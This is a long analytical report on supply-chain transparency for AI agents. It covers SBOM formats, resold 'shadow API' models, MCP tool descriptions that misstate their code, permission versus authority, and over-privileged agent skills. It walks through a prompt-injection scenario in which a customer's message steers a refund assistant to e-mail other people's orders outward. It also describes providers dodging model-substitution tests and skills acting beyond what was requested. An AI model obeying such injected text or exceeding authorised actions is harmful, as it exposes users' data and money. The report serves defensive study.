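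SPDX, the other main format, has been slower to cover services. The ISO/IEC draft international standard for SPDX 3.0 divides the format into profiles, which are sets of fields for particular purposes. It includes profiles for AI, datasets and builds but none for services. Version 3.1 adds a services profile. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate for testing on 26 January 2026 and warned that some features might change or disappear before the final release. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026), co-chair of the group responsible for the AI and dataset profiles, describes package-based SBOMs as insufficient for managing supply chain risks in cloud-native environments. Her slides also outline plans for a second release candidate.

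The SPDX profile differs somewhat in emphasis from CycloneDX's service fields. It is meant for tasks such as checking that a provider stores data in an authorised country, comparing availability promises, and finding out whether a service is vulnerable because of its software or because it was misconfigured. A buyer would do these tasks for a service it already knows it uses, so they are less help to a reviewer of the refund assistant, who first has to discover that the translation service exists.

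### How an accurate list goes out of date

The library reads the translation service's address at run time, which is an example of late binding. The analytics endpoint binds early because its address is written in the code and changes only when somebody edits the code.

Suppose an inventory correctly names the assistant's translation provider on 1 March. On 1 April, the person who runs the assistant switches to a cheaper provider by changing the address in the configuration file. The hashes of all 50 components are unchanged and nobody has built a new version, so CISA's rule of a new SBOM for each version doesn't require one. The inventory still lists the old provider, even though the text now goes to a company it doesn't mention.

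In that example, somebody at the customer's end could remember making the change. A service can also change while its address stays the same. With software as a service (SaaS), a provider runs the software and customers use it over a network. According to CISA's *Software Transparency in SaaS Environments* (2024), a white paper by a community working group, operators may install new code several times a day, often without the customer being able to see it. A provider can also guard against a flaw by blocking malicious requests before they reach the vulnerable software. The component list would then correctly show a vulnerable library, even though the service was already protected.

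When a model chooses which tools to use, its calls to outside services can differ from one run to the next. One customer's message might lead an agent to use a translation tool, while the next might lead it to use a search tool from another company. Even an accurate list of the first run's calls would omit the second company.

An author can record who will choose a service and what the options are, even if nobody has made the choice yet. The entry for the translation service could state that the address comes from a named setting and that the operator may choose between two approved providers. CycloneDX has no dedicated service field for this, so the author would have to put it in `properties`, a general list of names and values. Since version 1.7, the format has offered a similar option for components that a package expects to find on the customer's machine, letting an author give a range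 of acceptable versions instead of a single one.

Another approach is to take an inventory of the running system. CycloneDX lets an author record the stage at which the data was gathered. The options in Ecma International's standard include "operations", for software that is running, and "discovery", for services seen by observing a network. Such an inventory would have included the new translation provider on 1 April if the assistant had translated anything during the observation. However, it describes the system only at the time it is taken, and could be wrong again after the next configuration change.

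In their proposal for an AI BOM, Friedman and Leiserson argue that it can show what a system is built from but can't capture the system's state at a particular moment, especially when agents start, call outside tools and disappear once a task is done. They also want producers to record "known unknowns" explicitly. For example, an entry could read "translation provider: chosen by the operator", so that a reviewer would know to ask the operator.

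### Resold models

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured one version of this problem in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without documenting where they send the requests. Customers use them because they are cheaper than the official service or because the model's maker doesn't sell access in their country.

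The team began with 2,113 papers with published code from the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences. They found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, of which 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for those shadow APIs' addresses, collected any new ones from the projects they found, and repeated the search until no more appeared. In total, they found 17 shadow APIs, used in 187 papers.

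The researchers looked for projects that kept the official model's name but replaced the official provider's address with another one. A component list would not reveal this change, because the client library and its version can stay the same. The model's name in the code also identifies the wrong company. Eleven of the 17 services ran on OneAPI or a program derived from it. OneAPI is open-source software that provides a single interface, in OpenAI's format, to models from many providers and can route requests among them.

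To see which models were answering, the team tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three of the services. They used a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the check. Another three (12.50%) didn't fail, but their answers were far from the official model's by the method's measure of distance.

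On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. If a developer tested a medical assistant with the official model and then ran it through one of these services, the test results might no longer apply.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, which could be due to an unstable service rather than a different model. A fingerprint that matches another model is better evidence of substitution, but it is still probabilistic. The team chose the three services for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and they don't extend the results to the other 14. The 45.83% therefore applies only to 24 endpoints and shouldn't be read as the share of resold models that are fake.

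Substitution can happen even without a dishonest reseller. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider with too many requests for one version of a model might send some to a less busy version. The customer then doesn't get what it paid for, and may be unable to tell because it can't inspect the model's weights or the provider's machines. The paper also describes how providers might avoid detection, by sending only a random share of requests to a cheaper model or by recognising test questions and answering them with the genuine model. Passing one test would then be weak evidence about which model handles later requests.

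If a system calls a reseller's shadow API but its documents name only OpenAI, the call is undocumented, regardless of which model is behind it. If the documents name the reseller, the call is documented, but the description of the model may still be false, because whoever writes the entry would normally copy the model's name and version from the provider.

These results come from research code and the team's test questions, not from the network traffic of products in use, so they can't show how often a deployed assistant or browser extension contacts a service that its documents omit. Measuring that would mean recording the traffic of a sample of products and comparing every destination with the services named in each product's documents. The shadow API study does show that developers often redirect model calls by changing an address, at least in academic work. Many of the researchers using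 these shadow services were in countries with restricted access to the official ones.

### Do a provider's subcontractors count?

A reseller is an extreme example of a common arrangement in which one provider depends on others. CISA's white paper describes a service that uses one company to check users' identities and another to store their data. The customer sees a single service. The paper adds that there is no widely accepted definition of how far a component inventory for such a service should extend, so two providers can include different components and produce lists that nobody can sensibly compare.

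There is a good case for counting subcontractors as dependencies, because if the company that hosts the payment service has an outage, the refund assistant can't make refunds. Customer data may also end up with a firm the customer has never heard of. Both main formats allow for this. CycloneDX has transitive dependencies, and SPDX lists finding "4th party" providers (a supplier's suppliers) among the uses of its new profile. CISA's 2026 rules already require an SBOM to list indirect components, so it may seem odd to treat indirect services more leniently.

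Indirect services are harder to track than indirect components. An indirect component is inside the package, where somebody can find it, and it stays there until the next version. But the payment service can replace a subcontractor without telling the company that runs the refund assistant. The chain of services also has no natural end, since the hosting company depends on other companies for its network connections and electricity.

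A system can depend on a service it doesn't call. If the payment service sends a transaction to another company for a fraud check, the payment service makes that call, so it isn't an undocumented call by the refund assistant, even if the assistant's documents omit it. The assistant may still depend on the fraud check, because a refund could fail without it.

A workable rule might require an entry for any subcontractor that receives data the system sent or can change the answer the system gets back. A company that stores the usage data for the analytics provider would need an entry, and so would a company whose model does the translating for the translation service. The payment service's electricity supplier would not. A buyer whose main worry is outages would have to ask for more than this rule requires.

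Even this shorter list depends on the provider's cooperation. If the translation company refuses to name the firm whose model it uses, the inventory should record that it withheld the name, and if nobody has asked, the inventory should list the name as "unknown".

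## Tool descriptions that disagree with the code

An inventory can name an outside service correctly without recording what the service does. A language model has to rely on the tool description for that information, and MCP does not ensure that the description is accurate.

Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) lets a server add optional details to a tool description, such as an output format and annotations that label facts like whether the tool only reads data. The specification doesn't list the tool's code among the things a server sends. Some models receive even less than the server sends. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), an experiment with simulated tools, the model by default received only each tool's name, description and parameters, and not the field that recorded the tool's effect.

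*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a tool for looking up a user's profile in a database. The tool's code fetches the user's name and e-mail address, as its description suggests, but also writes the current time into the user's record. If the developer replaced this code with a command that deletes the record, the model would still receive the same description.

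The wording of a description also affects which tool a model chooses. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offered models several servers that did the same job. The models chose the server with a well-written description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. A developer can therefore attract more calls by editing only the description, even if the new text is false.

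### A definition and seven subtypes

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give this kind of mismatch a formal definition. They compare a tool's description (including its name and input format) with its code in two respects: its functionality, meaning the task it performs, and its effects, meaning what it changes, consumes or sends elsewhere along the way. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if at least one of these statements is true:

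- claimed functionality ≠ actual functionality
- actual effects ⊈ disclosed effects

The symbol ⊈ means that at least one actual effect is undisclosed. A tool is inconsistent if its functionality is either more or less than described, but a disclosed effect doesn't have to occur. For example, if a developer warns that a tool writes to a file and it never does, the warning doesn't count as an inconsistency.

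Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, and illustrate them all with a tool that searches for files.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does | Omission or overclaim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches local files and cloud storage | Omission |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files | Overclaim |
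| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file | Both |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name | Neither, because the text is too vague to compare |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk, then searches | Omission |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Opens the folder's permissions to every user, then searches | Omission |
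| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server | Omission |

The formal definitions of the three subtypes don't cover every inconsistency. Undeclared functionality requires the code to do everything the description claims and more, overclaimed functionality requires it to do only part of that, and misclaimed functionality requires it to do none of what is claimed. A tool that claims to search local and cloud files but searches local files and e-mail is inconsistent under the main definition, yet doesn't exactly fit any subtype.

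The data leakage example is also a service invocation, and it is undocumented if the manual and the other documents omit it too. The cloud search in the first row could be undocumented in the same way, even though Shi and colleagues classify it as functionality rather than an effect.

### How DCIChecker works

Shi's team built a program called DCIChecker to find these inconsistencies. It starts by searching a server's Python code for the four usual ways of registering a tool. For each tool, it extracts the name, input format, description and entry function (the function that runs when a model calls the tool). When developers don't write a separate description, the Python software kit for MCP uses the function's docstring, a note at the top of the function that programmers write mostly for each other.

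DCIChecker then assembles a "code bundle". This contains the entry function, the project's own functions that it reaches within three levels of calls, and a list of sensitive calls, such as those that contact a network or delete files. The bundle includes any network address fixed in the code, but has only a placeholder for an address that the program works out at run time.

Stopping at depth three loses little of a project's own code. Of the calls that led beyond that limit, only 4.7% went to more of the project's functions, but 43.3% went to external libraries, whose code the bundle leaves out. If one of the refund assistant's tools used the translation library, DCIChecker would probably detect the call to the library but not the request that the library sends to the translation service. It also skips libraries that Shi's team listed as benign, including pickle, although loading a pickle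 file can run code.

Next, DCIChecker has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) compare the description with the bundle twice, once to check that they are consistent and once to look for inconsistencies. Both prompts include the seven subtypes, and the model answers each with a label and the reasons for it. If the two labels are the same, DCIChecker accepts the result. If they differ, even if only about the subtype, DCIChecker gives the model both sets of reasons in a third prompt and has it arbitrate.

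The team used two opposed prompts because a model's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. They tested this on 400 hand-checked pairs of descriptions and code. When prompted to look for consistency, the model found only 47.21% of the inconsistent pairs. When prompted to look for inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the pairs it flagged were consistent. With arbitration, DCIChecker had a recall of 97.46% and a precision of 96.00%.

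### What it found

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 Python servers from public marketplaces and extracted 19,200 tools. Of these, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 valid description-code pairs. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of the valid pairs. The second percentage better reflects how often descriptions are wrong, because it excludes tools that have none. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool.

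Missing descriptions may be rarer on servers that people run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) randomly sampled the official registry and found that 2,759 of the 2,766 tools on working servers had a description. Shi's team read published source code, which can include abandoned and half-finished projects, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools made up 8% of all servers but accounted for 60% of the cases. On servers with more than one flagged tool, about two thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype, perhaps because developers reuse templates and repeat habits. Anyone who finds one bad description on a server therefore has good reason to check its other tools, looking first for the same fault.

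Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. The three kinds of undeclared side effect together made up 24.8%. The remaining 39.8% were undeclared, misclaimed or ambiguous functionality. Each tool counts only under its main subtype, even if it has several faults, so the share of flagged tools with an undeclared side effect could be higher than 24.8%.

All these figures are for servers whose source code is public. A customer who calls a remote server usually can't compare its tool descriptions with its code. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the annotations of 98,291 tools on remote servers without calling any of them, and says that measuring how far annotations differ from real behaviour requires analysing the implementation. Approving a fixed version of the description doesn't solve this. *ToolContractGate* (2026) presents a system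 that checks each call against an approved description, but acknowledges that a tool could keep its name, inputs and read-only label while the software behind it started writing records.

### How many cases it missed

The 97.46% recall is correct for the 400 pairs the team checked, but it probably overstates the share of inconsistencies DCIChecker found in the whole dataset. The team chose 200 pairs that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it hadn't. They found 8 false positives among the flagged pairs and 5 missed inconsistencies among the others, so DCIChecker had found 192 of the 197 inconsistent pairs in the sample.

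In the full dataset, though, unflagged pairs outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so a small error rate among them means many more missed cases than the balanced sample suggests. The table applies the sample's error rates to all 17,030 valid pairs. This is a rough calculation from the published counts, not a result that Shi and colleagues report.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
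| Valid pairs | 1,907 | 15,123 | 17,030 |
| Inconsistent in the checked sample | 192 of 200 (96%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | |
| Estimated inconsistent pairs | about 1,830 | about 380 | about 2,210 |

On these figures, DCIChecker found about 1,830 of 2,210 inconsistent pairs, a recall of about 83%. About 13% of the valid pairs would be inconsistent, rather than 11.20%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only five missed cases. A 95% confidence interval for 5 in 200 runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which implies about 120 to 870 missed cases and a recall of 68% to 94%. Checking another thousand unflagged pairs would narrow this range considerably. Even so, 83% recall is good for an automatic tool, and the correction makes the problem look slightly more common.

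### What a wrong description can cause

Shi and colleagues also inspected individual cases by hand and identified five consequences. They didn't run the tools against live systems, so the cases show what the code would do rather than recorded harm.

When a tool's description doesn't match its code, the agent can fail at its task. One tool described as a weather forecast looked up exchange rates. The tool can also do something nobody expected. One database tool was supposed to run queries "safely", but it ran any command it received without validating it, and saved the changes. A tool can also use up the machine's resources without anyone noticing. One that extracted text from documents also saved an intermediate file on each run, and these files could gradually fill the disk.

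The fourth consequence is a loss of privacy. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an external service. Another, described as simply repeating a message, added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. The last consequence is that an attacker could create such a mismatch deliberately. The code alone often won't show whether a developer made a mistake or meant to deceive.

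The most worrying case may be a tool for placing orders on MAX, a trading exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order before the tool submitted it, but the code submitted orders immediately. Shi and colleagues class this partly as overclaimed functionality, but the missing function was a safeguard, which makes the fault more serious than that label suggests.

The application that runs the model might not ask for approval either. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits that support MCP and found that 32 had no approval step by default. They also estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. Some server developers rely on the application to ask for confirmation. One mapping server, for example, skips its own confirmation because, according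 to its documentation, MCP clients control destructive calls themselves.

### The earlier MCPDiff study

Li and colleagues had already compared descriptions with code on a larger scale, using a program called MCPDiff on 10,240 servers. MCPDiff uses a language model to list the features in a server's code and in its documentation, then measures the similarity of the two lists as the share of the code's features that the documentation covers.

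| Match | Share of features that agree | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 5,303 |
| Mostly | 80–100% | 3,544 |
| Partial | 40–80% | 1,079 |
| Rare | Less than 40% | 314 |

The last two groups contain 1,393 servers, or 13.6%. This share can't be compared directly with the 35% in Shi's study, which counted a server if even one of its tools was inconsistent. Li and colleagues don't report MCPDiff's precision or recall, so it is hard to know how many of the 1,393 are real mismatches.

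MCPDiff takes its descriptions from files such as the README, the introductory page of a software project. People read the README before installing a server, but the model receives separate tool descriptions. For example, Li and colleagues found that the documentation for longport-mcp, a server for a trading platform, omitted the functions that submit and cancel orders. If the server offers these functions to the model under clear names, the model has information about them that the person who installed the server lacks.

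Another of their cases is killtree, a function in the mcpx-py framework that can stop any process on the machine. This is a serious power to leave undocumented, but a function in a package isn't necessarily a tool that a model can call. A reviewer would have to check whether the server offers it as a tool before concluding that an agent could use it.

MCPDiff ignores overclaims, which are descriptions of features the code lacks, on the grounds that a missing feature can't do hidden damage. That reasoning holds for the file search that never looks in the cloud, but not for the trading tool on MAX, whose description included a user approval step that the code left out.

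When Shi and colleagues compared the two programs on their hand-checked pairs, MCPDiff found 90 of the 197 inconsistencies and DCIChecker found 192. The comparison favours DCIChecker, since 192 of the 197 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them. Shi's team also had to rebuild MCPDiff from its published description. In a second test, on 280 inconsistent pairs that the team constructed, the gap depended heavily on the subtype of inconsistency. MCPDiff found 38 of the 40 data leaks and DCIChecker found all 40, but MCPDiff found only 20 of the 40 cases of undeclared functionality, while DCIChecker found 38.

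### Which omissions matter

A developer could reasonably object that a description is only a summary and can't list everything a program does. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and put 65% of them in a group whose descriptions averaged 1.26 sentences. Every extra sentence also gives the model more text to process. The formal definition makes no allowance for summaries, so even the profile tool that records when somebody last looked up a user would be inconsistent.

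DCIChecker is more lenient than the definition. In arbitration, a language model classifies an alleged inconsistency as "a significant violation or a trivial nitpick", but the prompt doesn't define "significant". DCIChecker flagged 200 of the 400 checked pairs. At least 103 of those 200 must have gone to arbitration, because the published precision and recall imply that the prompt looking for consistency flagged only 97. The total of 1,907 therefore depends partly on what one language model classified as significant. The human reviewers agreed with 192 of the 200 flagged pairs, which is reassuring, although they also built the tool.

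A more useful test would be whether knowing the omitted fact would change the decision to call the tool. The time of the last lookup would rarely make a difference. Uploading a PDF that was supposed to stay local would matter to anyone with a confidential document, and placing an order without approval would matter to almost everyone.

Whether a tool is destructive depends on the consequences of its actions rather than their technical form. *Small agents should know what their tools do* treats sending an e-mail as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Yao and colleagues call a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. People and language models seem to apply this standard similarly. Two human annotators labelled a sample of tools without seeing the models'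 labels, and their joint label matched the models' label for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. A tool description that omits any of these powers leaves out something most callers would want to know.

Other omissions matter only to some callers. Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that also saves the name of the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Most people who want a forecast would use it anyway, but somebody planning a confidential business trip might not.

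Annotations could record some of these facts without lengthening the description, since MCP already has labels for read-only and destructive tools. But *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* found that 58.8% of tools had no annotations. In 39 of the 41 applications and developer kits that Yao and colleagues examined, labelling a tool as destructive did not affect whether the user had to approve the call. Under the specification, applications are also not supposed to trust annotations unless they trust the server, because a developer who wrote a false description can just as easily add a false label.

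Information that isn't needed to call a tool can still affect the decision to install the system. Suppose the refund assistant had a tool described as "Refund an order", and its code also sent a report to the usage-analytics endpoint. The report has no bearing on whether a customer should get a refund, so the model doesn't need that information, but a company deciding whether to install the assistant might care a great deal about it. The developer could reasonably leave the endpoint out of the tool description if another document mentioned it, but none of the refund assistant's documents do.

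## Permissions, authority and what agent skills declare

A reviewer with an accurate description of every tool in a system may still not know what the system can do, because a program can feed one tool's output into another and get other programs to act for it. Computer security researchers studied this problem long before language models existed, and their main distinction is between permission and authority.

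### Permission and authority

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, defines permission and authority and shows how a program's authority can exceed its permissions when another program acts for it. In his example, a program called Alice has permission to write to the file where a Unix computer keeps its user accounts. A second program, Bob, doesn't, but it has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice's code writes whatever text Bob sends, Bob has the authority to write to the file, even though an accurate list of Bob's permissions wouldn't include it.

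Bob's authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions. If a programmer rewrote Alice to ignore Bob's text, Bob would lose the authority even though no permissions had changed. A different change to Alice could expand Bob's authority while the access list stayed the same.

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether Bob could ever affect a particular object. Miller compares several things the reviewer might calculate, including these four:

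| Calculation | Difficulty | Can the reviewer rely on a "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's current permissions | Trivial | No, because Bob may have indirect access |
| Bob's eventual authority | Intractable, because it depends on what every program involved will do | Yes |
| An upper limit that ignores behaviour and counts every permitted path | Easy | Yes, but it also rejects many harmless arrangements |
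| An upper limit that uses the known behaviour of some programs | Feasible | Yes, with fewer false alarms |

Both upper limits contain everything in Bob's eventual authority, and the one that uses known behaviour is the smaller (EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA in Miller's notation). If an object is missing from either limit, Bob can't affect it, but he may still be able to affect an object that is missing from his permissions. Miller's definitions were informal. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal versions based on a small programming calculus in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

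### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Programs often have far more authority than their job requires. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give the example of Solitaire. It needs only to draw in its window, receive the player's input and perhaps save a game, but on a typical operating system it runs with all of the user's authority and could read the user's e-mail without breaking any rule.

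They trace part of the problem to how programs refer to files. The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to the copying program. Since the user might type any name, the program has to be able to open every file the user can. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the same copy, but the user's command shell opens both files first and passes the open files to the program. The program then needs access to only those two files.

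Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program tries to open a file, it presents no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, in which each door opens only for approved people.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident that ambient authority made possible at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.) Staff gave a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX a licence to write to files there, so that it could record statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked that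 the compiler had its licence and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost the billing information.

Each arrangement was reasonable by itself, since the compiler needed to save its statistics and users needed to choose where their output went. Hardy blames the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Miller and his co-authors call a program in this position a deputy, and a confused deputy if somebody manipulates it into using its authority inappropriately. Hardy adds that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when staff added the licence. A reviewer who read only that code would not have found the fault.

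Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give the compiler a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would have one such reference for its statistics and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so knowing the billing file's name would no longer be enough to overwrite it. Security researchers call these references "capabilities", a different sense of the word from something a system can do. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that systems built on capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

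An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts on requests from its user, instructions in its skills and text in the documents it reads, while using credentials that somebody set up beforehand. These requests and instructions all reach the model as text, which makes it hard to tie each action to the person entitled to ask for it.

### Three accurate permissions

Suppose the refund assistant's documents listed permission to read order records, read customers' messages and send e-mail. The list would be accurate and no entry would seem alarming, but a customer could write a message telling the assistant to look up other people's orders and e-mail them to an outside address. The customer has no permission to read the order database, just as Bob had none to write to the accounts file. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about this combination of private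 data, untrusted content (text or images that an attacker could control) and a way to send data out.

Listing every combination would be impractical, since even ten capabilities can form 120 different groups of three. An entry describing the path would be more useful, for example "text from customers can influence e-mails that contain order data".

Whether the attack would succeed depends on how the assistant behaves. A reviewer of conventional code might be able to establish that nothing in a customer's message can change the address on an e-mail, but it is much harder to predict how a language model will respond to a message it has never seen. A reviewer who needs to be sure that the attack cannot succeed therefore has to ignore the assistant's behaviour and assume that data can move from any source to any outlet. Almost every assistant that answers customers' e-mails would fail by that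 standard, so the three-part test seems better suited to deciding which systems to examine first than which ones to ban.

### What 6,309 skills declare

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures what agent skills can do and how much of it their authors declare. A skill runs inside the agent's session and can use the files, network access and credentials already available there. Installing it therefore adds no permission, but the skill's author gains authority, in Miller's sense, by influencing how the agent uses the permissions it has.

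Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, the team scanned 3,947 skills from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from another, ClawHub. They sampled by popularity, using stars on skillsmp and downloads on ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which others already scrutinise, and those nobody used.

Language models then read every file in each skill's folder and listed the capabilities for which they found evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 processed 5,791 skills and Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed the other 518. They produced 70 different labels, which the researchers sorted into 11 groups. The models found evidence that half the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over a network, and 13% could access credentials. The combination that Willison warns about appeared in 628 skills, or 10%, although the team observed no leak through it.

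The scan classed 338 of these skills (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious, while 4,431 (70%) had at least one capability that the team considered elevated. A marketplace that checks only for malice would therefore pass most of the skills that a cautious user might want to know more about.

The skill format has an optional field, `allowed-tools`, where an author can list tools. Of the 6,061 skills whose header the researchers could parse, only 770 (12.7%) listed any. For these, the researchers compared the field with the capabilities that the model had inferred, using the five classes of capability that both could express, including shell commands, network access and reading files. They counted a skill as understating its capabilities if its files showed evidence of a class that the field didn't cover, and as overstating them if the field covered a class for which there was no evidence.

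| Result of the comparison | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| The field matched the files | 166 | 22% |
| The field only understated | 300 | 39% |
| The field only overstated | 147 | 19% |
| The field understated one class and overstated another | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 skills (59%) understated at least one class and 304 (39%) overstated one. Skill authors mostly left out shell commands and network access, and mostly overstated file reading. The comparison excluded access to credentials and environment variables (settings that often contain secret keys) because the field where authors declare access has no terms for them. A skill could therefore count as a match even if it read a password.

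The field appeared in 17.7% of readable skills on ClawHub and 9.9% on skillsmp. Among the skills that used it, 88% on ClawHub understated their capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The combined rate of 59% does not represent either marketplace and depends on how many skills the team sampled from each.

More skills have missing declarations than inaccurate ones. Only 770 skills have a readable declaration, so at least 3,661 of the 4,431 skills with an elevated capability have none.

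### Is an omission from this field an error?

The `allowed-tools` field may not be meant as a full list of the tools a skill uses. The specification defines it as a list of tools that the skill's author pre-approves. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes the prompt that asks the user to confirm its use, while unlisted tools remain available. An author who lists file reading may leave out the shell as a precaution, so that the user has to approve every command, but the study counts this omission as understatement.

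Some omissions may also occur because the classes overlap. A shell can run almost any program, including one that sends data over a network, so an author who lists the shell may reasonably think this covers network access. A class-by-class comparison could still count the network as missing.

Pandey and colleagues agree that the field grants approval but doesn't restrict anything. They also point out that when a skill leaves out a tool it uses, the confirmation prompt for that tool stays in place, whereas listing a tool it doesn't need removes the prompt. By that reasoning, the 304 skills that overstate their tools are a more direct security concern than the 457 that understate them, although the study's headline result is the understatement.

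The objection defends the authors well, since the 59% doesn't show that they were careless or dishonest. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to install a skill, because the format has no better source of this information. The only other relevant field is an optional line of free text about compatibility, which no program can reliably check against the code. The 59% is best read as how often a person would be misled by treating the field as a complete list.

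### Why Android apps err the other way

According to Pandey and colleagues, earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Amazon Alexa skills found the opposite fault: developers asked for more access than they needed. They attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so a developer who forgets one soon has a broken app, while an unnecessary request breaks nothing. An agent skill works whether or not its author fills in the field.

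This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. A test would require a marketplace where agents enforced the field. A lack of enforcement also can't explain why skill authors overstated file reading but understated shell and network access, since the field restricts none of the three. The researchers suggest that people over-request permissions they can name concretely and overlook more diffuse ones.

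### How far to trust the figures

The declaration results depend on the model's lists of capabilities, and the team had no independent record to check those lists against. The researchers read 140 apparently benign skills in full and found no missed threat, but this checked the verdicts about malice, not the capability lists. When they ran the skills, 91 of those that made declarations used a comparable capability, and 54 of these used one they hadn't declared, which is at least consistent with the declaration results.

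Several authors work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated the tool. The company keeps its prompts, scoring rules and full scan results private, so other researchers can't repeat the work. The sample also can't show rates for either marketplace as a whole, because the team selected skills by popularity and 266 of them came from a single publisher. The low use of the field is the most reliable finding, because counting how often it appears requires little judgement by a model.

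### Doing more than the task requires

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different fault, in which a skill does more than the user's request calls for. In one example, a skill analyses a code repository and sends the report to an outside address. The upload is legitimate if the user asked for the report to be sent there, but excessive if they wanted only a local summary.

They call an action over-privileged for a given request if it is of a sensitive type, such as running a command or sending data out, and at least one of these statements is true:

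- The request doesn't authorise the action.
- The skill can complete the task without the action.

The program SkillScope maps a skill's code and written instructions into a graph of actions, and a language model picks out those that might be excessive. SkillScope then generates requests that should trigger each suspect action and runs the skill in isolation, once normally and once with the action removed or disabled. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it.

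SkillScope examined 68,312 skills, found a suspect action in 8,328 and confirmed excess in 6,590 (9.6% of the total). The excess came from written instructions in 5,541 skills and from code in 1,498, with 449 in both groups, so a scanner that read only code would have missed most of the 6,590.

The researchers checked 300 of the 6,590 confirmed skills by hand and estimated that 94% of SkillScope's findings were correct. That is hard to reconcile with their separate accuracy test, in which SkillScope wrongly flagged 6 of 100 skills that had no excess. At that error rate, the roughly 62,000 skills without excess would produce about 3,700 false alarms, more than half of the confirmed total. The hand check is more direct evidence, and the 100 test skills may have been harder to judge than most because the team chose them to cover a range of operations. Still, 9.6% is probably best treated as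 a rough figure.

The 59% from the study of declarations measures understatement, a mismatch between a document and a skill, which the skill's author can fix by editing the document. SkillScope's 9.6% measures excess, a mismatch between an action and a request, and fixing it means changing what the skill does. A skill that declares network access can still upload a report that the user wanted kept local, while another might upload a report only when asked but never declare network access. Because excess depends on the request, a fixed list of tools can't rule it out, although a document could state when an upload is allowed.

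### Access used for another purpose

Some faults would remain even if a skill had only the access it needed. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that promises to let users "talk to your Apple Health data". The skill has to read health data to do that, but its instructions also send the user's health questions, along with a secret key, to a company that the description doesn't name.

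Their program, also called SkillPrivus, reads a skill without running it. A language model extracts each "data move", an instance of reading, inferring, saving, sending or deleting information. It then judges whether the move fits the skill's stated purpose and the usual expectations for that kind of data. Of 563 skills that handled personal data, SkillPrivus flagged 307 (54.5%) for at least one move. Excess access accounted for only 2.4% of the 2,144 flagged moves. Over half involved kinds of information beyond the stated purpose, and about a third involved an unsuitable recipient.

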